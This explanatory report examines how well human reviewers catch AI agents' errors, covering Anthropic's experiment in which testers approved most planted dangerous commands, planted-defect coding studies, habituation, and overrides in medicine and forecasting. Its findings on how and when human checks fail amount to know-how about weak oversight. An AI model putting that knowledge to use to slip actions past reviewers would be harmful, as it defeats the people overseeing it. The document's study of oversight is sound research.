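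The bank's explanation didn't settle whose call figures were right. Even by the bank's own figure, 2,000 calls a week shared among 45 people is about 44 each, or nine per working day, which looks light for call-centre work. A measured drop in calls also depends on the periods compared, because calls can fall seasonally and a customer the bot fails may ring again the next morning. The bank's reversal is good evidence that it cut jobs on too little information, but weaker evidence that the bot worked badly.

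Staffing announcements are generally a poor guide to a bot's quality. According to ITPro, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, says the company has cut 4,000 customer-service roles in favour of AI agents. But in Salesforce's 2025 account of the help site, a senior director on the launch team said AI had not reduced his need for staff.

### Customers who could not reach a person

Customers are less impressed than the vendors. ITPro cites a 2026 survey in which more than two thirds of customers weren't confident in how businesses use generative AI to deal with them, and half said these exchanges don't work.

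The survey result is compatible with a high resolution rate. If a bot resolves 76% of conversations and the outcomes are independent, a customer who contacts it four times has a 67% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.76⁴) and may well remember the failure best. The survey also covers all businesses, including those with bad bots, so it can't refute a claim about one vendor's product.

In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned, based partly on public complaints, that bank chatbots could trap customers in loops of repetitive, unhelpful answers with no way to reach a human. Those bots were simpler than today's, and complaints can't show how common the problem is, because most people never file one. But a containment rate would count customers trapped this way as successes, because the bot never handed them to a human.

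## How often do reviewers miss an agent's errors, and why?

Customers often can't tell whether a bot's answer is right until something goes wrong, such as a promised refund not arriving. Developers and support staff can judge an agent's work more easily because they see the command, code or draft on their screen. Researchers measure the share of an agent's errors that these reviewers catch, called the detection rate, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers notice.

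### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, when it announced the switch to auto mode in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

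Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

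| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom-left figures show that testers were less likely to catch the commands that the software check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two safeguards were independent, testers would be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, but they caught 6. Presumably some commands look more ordinary than others to both people and software.

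### Does the result apply to real work?

Anthropic had a reason to want a low number, since the experiment supported a product change it was announcing. It also decided which commands counted as dangerous and built the automated check to block such commands, so part of the 89% may come from using the same view of danger to build the check and to score it. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in this experiment, which makes the 89% hard to judge, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. This omission doesn't affect the 13.6% much. Users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of prompts, so the testers were clearly doing more than refusing at random, though not a lot more.

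The testers also had little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas many harmful commands in real work look routine.

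There is some evidence that higher stakes don't make reviewers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The answers are self-reported, and developers in safety-critical work may be more honest about their habits, but the survey makes it harder to blame the 13.6% on testers who didn't care.

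The result is also uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. It could mean that about one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. If an agent proposes ten dangerous commands to one user over a year, the chance that she refuses at least one is 13.6% in the first case and 77% (1 − 0.864¹⁰) in the second, where one refusal might be enough to make her look into the other nine. A team could find out which case it is in by planting several errors per reviewer.

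### Is approving almost everything a mistake?

If most permission prompts cover harmless commands, as Anthropic believes, then users who approve 97% of them are nearly always right to approve. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. A user who approved 97% of prompts and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would still be right in more than 99.9% of her approvals.

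Skipping the reading can be a sensible use of time. At ten seconds per prompt, reading 1,000 prompts takes 2.8 hours, and in this example she would see one dangerous command, which she may still fail to recognise. Reading every prompt isn't worth the time if the typical damage is a deleted scratch folder that takes ten minutes to rebuild, but it is well worth it if the damage is the loss of a production database.

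So a high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness. But the defence of the 97% rate is that most prompts are unnecessary, which doesn't show that the prompts work. Approval prompts exist to stop the rare command that should not run, and the experiment tested that case.

Willison found it easy to believe that the automated check does better than people, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims, though his doubts were about the software, not the figure for human reviewers. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

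Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This may be consistent with the 13.6% detection rate, because the experiment measured only how well people catch errors while answering many prompts in a row, which is different from deciding to inspect one important action.

### Other experiments with planted errors

Reviewers caught a larger share of errors in studies that gave them fewer and larger things to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the basic checks that everyone had to run. The instructions had warned that those checks didn't cover every requirement. One of these two tasks was to total a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting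 them.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. On 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Stage reached | Out of 71 silent defects |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
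| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants who took another route found two more defects, bringing the total to 28. A log that recorded only whether a person did something before accepting the code would show checking on 92% of these tasks. Much of this checking didn't help, because people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Five times, a participant ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't understand what the output meant.

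The 39% is an average over defects that varied widely in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the scores for their first three solutions. One participant said he suspected "a trap in the questions" from then on. People seldom get such a clear warning at work, so the rate there is probably closer to the first-round figure.

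*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something.

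The published counts imply that the third group blocked the smallest share of the agent's unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve every action and 54% for the automated review. Members of the third group let through 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which they had personally approved when the system asked. So in Yan's setting, unlike Anthropic's, people did about as well as the software. The tasks were easier to judge, because anybody who asked the agent to "book a flight" can recognize a purchase they didn't request.

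| Experiment | What reviewers had to notice | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Wrong code that passed basic checks | 39% |
| Yan, own rules | Unrequested actions, 7 of 18 | about 40% |
| Dong and colleagues | Wrong AI scores for teaching videos | 44% |
| Yan, each action approved | Unrequested actions, 7 of 18 | about 60% |

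These figures don't give a typical detection rate that a team could use, but they suggest that missing half of an agent's errors is normal, even among people who volunteered to check.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied people's reliance on machines long before language models, mostly in aviation and other control tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed that work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and distinguished two problems. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't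 remove complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

The Python study fits this account quite well. Participants who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing the subject seems to help reviewers more than experience with agents does.

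Complacency may also return quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. Across all tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

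People don't always defer to machines, however. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the summer of 2023. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

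About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

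The discriminatory model still influenced people. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who saw its grades favoured men. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination.

These reviewers overrode good and bad advice at about the same rate, so their override rate carried almost no information about which model they were using. However, the generic model predicted the applicants' performance better, with a reported accuracy of about 91% against 85%. For a professional paid by performance, following it was an error only by a standard of fairness that did not affect her pay. The reviewers could also form opinions about the applicants easily. Someone who already has a favourite candidate can ignore a grade without effort, but a developer has to read 300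 lines of code before disagreeing with them, so automation bias is probably strongest where disagreeing takes the most work.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Unlike complacency, it makes the prompt itself lose its effect, whatever the person thinks of the agent. The most direct evidence is that refusals fell as sessions in Anthropic's experiment got longer.

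Some of that fall may come from differences between testers rather than declining attention. Testers who read each prompt get through fewer in an hour, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. If so, comparing them with early-session testers exaggerates how much any individual's attention declined. An experiment could separate the two causes by randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command and making sure every tester reached it.

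People's own accounts also suggest habituation. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a new permission system on 16 people. Only 3 said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. In Claude Code, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

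Showing people fewer prompts may not help them catch more errors. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, against 18 for people asked to approve every action, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. This is only partial evidence against habituation as the main problem, because 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to set in and the groups differed in other ways. People who wrote a rule requiring a prompt may also have felt they had already taken the precaution. A team that cuts its prompts by 40% should still measure whether people read the rest more carefully rather than assume it.

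### Rare errors are harder to find

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who almost never find anything learn that "nothing here" is nearly always correct, so they stop searching sooner.

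Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of those misses happened because volunteers pressed the button too quickly. Volunteers who could correct their previous answer often did so, because they had seen the target just after pressing. An agent that waited a few seconds before running an approved command would give its user the same chance to correct a mistake, but the delay wouldn't help a user who hadn't looked at the command.

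The effect could partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among dozens of prompts, did so much worse than Yan's participants, for whom 7 of 18 actions were out of line. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little. Wolfe and colleagues varied only the share of bad items, which neither of these experiments did.

If the effect carries over to agents, reviewers catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as it improves. The figures in this table are invented to show a possible result, with reviewers overriding 1% of correct outputs throughout.

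| Per 1,000 reviewed outputs | Old agent | Somewhat better agent | Much better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Override rate | 9.9% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

The somewhat better agent makes 40% fewer errors than the old one, and reviewers override it much less often. But more of its errors reach customers, because reviewers miss twice the share of them. The much better agent is safer than the old one despite the weaker review.

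How much a team should worry about reviewers becoming less attentive depends on how many errors they already miss. Reviewers who miss 10% of errors could get much worse. But if they already miss 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, an agent that makes more than 13.6% fewer errors of the same kinds will leave fewer undetected, even if the reviewers stop catching any.

### Time pressure

Careful checking takes time. In the Python study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped. Still, interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 regular AI users suggest that people under deadline knowingly check less. One said he was "more mindless" when rushing, because he just needed to finish.

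Agents add to this pressure by producing more to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. If reviewers' hours stayed the same, they would have about 35% as much time for each line (1 / 2.83). Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines over that period. This suggests they paid less attention but doesn't establish it, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

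Under enough pressure, people stop reviewing altogether. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Human review catches none of the errors in a change that no person looked at, and a log that counts an AI tool's comments as review hides this.

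None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so it is unknown how much a given amount of time pressure reduces error detection. Managers can relieve time pressure directly, unlike habituation, by giving reviewers more time or less to review.

### Prompts without the information needed to judge

Even a reviewer with unlimited time may lack the information needed to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script, and the prompt doesn't show which files the script will change.

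Some prompts give even less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. It also observes that products show the most when they ask about file edits, which appear as a before-and-after comparison, and the least when they ask about commands, which often appear as a single raw line. Yet commands can do damage outside the project and are harder to undo. This difference in what users see may help explain why some developers in the survey read the agent's code closely, since they can judge it, but approve its commands with little checking.

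Showing reviewers more information doesn't reliably help them catch errors. In later experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants, people decided whether an agent's finished answer to a question was correct. Of three designs, a flowchart of the agent's steps led participants to find the fewest errors. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had approached the question in a reasonable way. A later display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The added confidence is a reason to test a new review screen with planted errors before relying on it.

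Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code doesn't seem to help much either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for complex passages. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as reading no more thoroughly.

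In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Telling the engineers that the author had used AI changed neither their ratings nor the number of comments they left. The study did not measure how many bugs the engineers found, but the researchers noticed that some left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study they made at least one comment compulsory.

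## When does an override not correct an error?

Missed errors make an agent's override rate too low, but people also raise the rate by changing or rejecting correct work. A team that counts every override as an agent error may supervise an agent more closely than it needs. The false override rate *f* doesn't show why people override correct work.

| Reason | Example | What the team learns about the agent |
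| --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | An employee shortens a polite reply | At most, that it needs a style guide |
| Changed requirement | A user sees the monthly sales chart she asked for and decides she wants a weekly one | Nothing |
| Missing context | A customer cancelled by phone, and the agent can't see phone notes | It needs access to the notes |
| Impatience | A user stops a long test run | It may be slow, but its work may be fine |
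| Distrust | A manager rewrites every refund decision because the agent once got one badly wrong | Very little about its current work |
| Human mistake | An employee changes a correct price to last year's | It was right |

Taste explains about a tenth of the edits in DECODE, a dataset of code completions, and a similar share of the unadopted review suggestions that Zhong and colleagues labelled.

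Overrides caused by missing context are the hardest to classify. If the agent confirms a delivery to a customer who cancelled by phone, the reply is wrong, even though the agent made sensible use of the information it had. It would be unfair to count this against a model when comparing it with another. But a team deciding whether the agent may send replies without review should count it as an error, because the next customer who cancels by phone will get the same wrong reply.

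### Why users interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code and group the users' reasons. The most common were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing the code | 7% |
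| To change the requirements midway | 5% |

The last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, don't suggest that the agent made a mistake. Some of these users stopped it because it had already done enough.

The two largest groups are harder to interpret. The 32% includes interruptions that supply a fact the agent lacked as well as those that correct a mistake. The 17% combines slowness with "excessive" work, which can be an error, as when an agent rewrites ten files after the user asked for one. The five groups add up to 68% because Anthropic's list is not exhaustive. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns. If they have the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to give context or corrections in about 2.9% of turns.

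Claude's classification adds more uncertainty. A user who gives up in frustration and finishes the job by hand may leave much the same record as one who got enough help, and a model may not reliably tell them apart. Anthropic says privacy constraints kept it from manually inspecting the underlying data, although it checked classifications against internal data where it could. A company could test its own labels by asking a few hundred users, just after they stop the agent, why they stopped it.

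### Doctors who override drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have recorded overrides for much longer than AI companies have. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a high dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. The override corrects an error if the warning didn't apply to that patient. Researchers can check this later by reading the patient's records.

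Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues examined in two studies how often prescribers overrode alerts and whether the overrides were appropriate. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that in the earlier study, doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and about half of the overrides were appropriate. The later study, published in 2018, covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *73 of medication related ehr alerts are overridden* reports that prescribers there overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

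If the 60% applies to those three types of alert, doctors rightly dismissed 44% of the alerts (73.3% × 60%) and wrongly dismissed 29%. At most 56% of the alerts were therefore correct, so doctors overrode at least 52% of the correct ones (29 / 56). A false override rate that high would make the raw override rate almost useless as an estimate of how often the software was wrong.

Whether an override was appropriate also depended heavily on the type of alert. When the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, compared with 26.4% when the suggestion was based on age. Healthcare Dive reports that most overrides were appropriate for alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and formulary substitutions (switches to the hospital's preferred drugs). A single override rate for all alerts would combine sound corrections with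 dangerous mistakes, so a team that logs overrides of an agent should at least separate them by type of output.

People who override often may have good reason to. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care from 2009 to 2011. Researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. But *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drugs that can harm the kidneys, found only 29.4% of 289 reviewed overrides appropriate. In that study, prescribers who overrode less often did only slightly better than those who overrode most.

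An inappropriate override doesn't always cause harm. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 43 cases where staff had overridden a warning against a drug combination that patients should not receive, and found that none led to injury. Zero injuries in 43 cases is still compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 7%. A team that judged overrides only by whether harm followed would miss most of the risky ones, because a risky override usually causes no harm.

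### Managers who adjust forecasts

Companies that sell physical goods use software to forecast demand. Managers often change the forecasts, and later sales show which version was closer. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. The same group's working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results for 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Managers had adjusted 19% of them. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, with extreme values removed.

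| | Software's forecast | After the manager's change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |

When manufacturers raised forecasts, the average error got worse but the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a few very bad adjustments seem to explain the worse average. At the retailer, the median error doubled as well.

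About a third of all adjustments went in the wrong direction, meaning that managers raised forecasts that were already too high or lowered ones that were already too low. For the retailer's raised forecasts, the share was 51%, about the same as a coin toss. Fildes and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimism about sales.

Larger changes were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, they were right about the direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. At the retailer the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that managers make large changes only when they trust their information, such as a planned promotion, while many small changes are based on weak information. They also cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without extra information, apparently because they saw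 patterns in random variation. In one, published in 1995, people kept adjusting even though the screen showed that the changes were costing them money.

How often a company overrode its software was a poor guide to how good its overrides were. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer adjusted only 8% to 14%, yet the retailer's upward adjustments did more harm. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments.

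### Merchants who override a stocking rule

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, used a randomized comparison of stores at a car-parts retailer to measure how overrides affected profit. The retailer's software recommended which parts to remove from which stores, and its merchants could overrule it. For about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

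The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products in the growth stage, probably because the software had little sales history for newer parts and the merchants' knowledge of the market added information. For mature and declining parts, years of sales data already contained most of what a merchant knew, and overrides lowered profit.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, had the opposite overall result. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants' changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The merchants changed the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm still calculated what to stock. This may be a better use of people because it adds their information without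 replacing the calculation. That would suggest letting a support employee tell an agent that a customer has cancelled, instead of having them rewrite the reply. But the two experiments also differed in their products and decisions, so this explanation is uncertain.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always bring higher profits. A merchant who orders too many of a high-margin part may make the forecast less accurate and still earn the company more, because running out would have cost more than the extra stock. Whether her override corrected an error therefore depends on whether the company judges it by accuracy or profit.

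### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

Overrides can also identify real errors under the right conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

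A technical fault then made the software misread some records, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions in a dataset of 11,802 referrals.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all marks and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. The gap shows that staff could partly tell wrong marks from correct ones, although they still followed most of the wrong marks and overrode many correct ones. Some overrides of correct marks were probably sound, because staff had to weigh recent investigations and what the caller said as well as the score.

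Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others. This supports the staff's decisions, although it rests on the social workers' judgement rather than on what later happened to the children.

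People may notice errors in one direction and accept errors in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An override log would have recorded the harsh errors much more often than the lenient ones.

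The hotline staff had the information from the call, could open the records that the software had misread, and had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but they studied the case after the fact and couldn't test each one separately. They also ask whether staff hired after the software arrived would do as well. A company that replaces its experienced support staff with people who have only reviewed an agent's drafts faces the same uncertainty.

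### Distrust of algorithms

People who see a machine make mistakes can develop algorithm aversion, even when the machine is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found this aversion in predictions of uncertain future events, such as sales or students' results, while automation bias appears more in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the right answer.

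Distrust can double an override rate even when the agent's error rate stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 5% error rate, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and override 2% of correct outputs. The override rate is 4.9%. After one mistake that the whole office hears about, reviewers start to override 8% of correct outputs, and the override rate rises to 10.6%. A team that withdraws the agent at 10% would be responding to reviewers' distrust, since the agent is no worse than before. A sudden rise probably reflects distrust if it starts on the day of a well-known failure and affects unrelated types of work.

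Some people may use an agent only if they can edit what it writes, even when the output contains no errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people gave up some accuracy for control over an algorithm's output, and in which having control made them less averse to the algorithm. An employee who changes a word in every draft may do it to make the reply feel like hers. If the team banned small edits to lower its override rate, she might stop using the drafts.

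Overrides can also reflect prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A court that treated those overrides as corrections would conclude that its software underestimated the risk of black defendants. A company could look for the same problem by comparing override rates between customer groups for outputs of similar quality.

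### What makes an override informative

Whether an override corrects an error seems to depend most on what the person knows that the software doesn't. Hotline staff could see records that the scoring software had read incorrectly, merchants helped with newer products, and forecasters did better when they made large changes. People who knew nothing the software lacked tended to add noise. Before relying on override rates, a team could list what its reviewers can see that the agent can't. If the list is empty, their overrides can still catch reasoning errors, but they need careful checking.

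An override is also more likely to correct an error if the person who makes it has to live with the result. A developer who maintains the code she edits will find out if her change broke it, whereas a support employee may never hear from the customer again. Without that feedback, people's own interests can shape their overrides. The working paper by Fildes and colleagues cites a study of a multinational company in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. A sales manager who raises a forecast to keep the shelves full may leave the warehouse to pay for unsold stock. Having a stake in the result isn't enough on its own, though. The hiring professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment were paid by results but often ignored useful grades.

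An override is more credible when it comes with a specific reason, because other people can check that reason. A reviewer can look up whether "the customer cancelled on Monday" is true, but "this doesn't look right" is too vague to check.

### Recording the reason

Many systems have users choose a reason for an override from a short menu. These reasons can separate cases that the override rate combines. The hospital in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) offered up to six, including "Inaccurate warning", "Patient tolerated before" and "Will monitor". A doctor who picks "Will monitor" accepts that the warning is correct and decides to take the risk, while one who picks "Inaccurate warning" is reporting a software error.

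The study shows how override reason codes can undercount bad alerts. Staff in the hospital's intensive care units overrode 26,501 alerts between June and November 2016 and chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of them (1.0%). Only 22 of the 493 people who overrode alerts ever used that code. Staff could skip giving a reason, and the software didn't let those who picked a code add a comment. An estimate based on this code would put bad alerts at about 1%, although earlier studies suggest that a large share of such alerts are unhelpful.

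The code was also often wrong. Two reviewers checked the 93 uses that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions:

| Type of alert | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

All 15 interaction warnings were accurate. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have discounted them because intensive care patients are closely monitored anyway. The 66% total is not much higher than the 60% Nanji and colleagues found for overrides in general, so the code alone did little to identify the justified ones. The criteria also mattered, since hardly any interaction warning could count as inaccurate under the reviewers' definition.

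A team can get more out of reason codes by checking a sample from each one. Take the 290 overridden drafts from the earlier support example, and suppose that staff gave these reasons and that an independent checker found these shares to be real errors:

| Reason given | Overrides | Real errors in the sample | Estimated corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong information | 110 | 90% | 99 |
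| Agent lacked information | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Wording | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| No reason | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Total | 290 | | 163 |

Overrides corrected real errors in about 163 of the 900 opened drafts, or 18%. The raw override rate of 32% greatly overstates corrections, while counting only "Wrong information" gives 12%, which understates them. Overrides without a reason affect the estimate a good deal, so making the reason optional is fine only if someone also checks the overrides that lack one. A few wording edits were also real corrections, for example where the draft had the wrong customer's name.

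The menu of override reasons should fit the work. The intensive care study cites earlier research in which customising the menu raised the share of appropriate responses by about 12%. A coding agent's menu might include "too slow" and "I changed my mind", which would make no sense for drug alerts. A free-text box next to the menu would show which reasons are missing.

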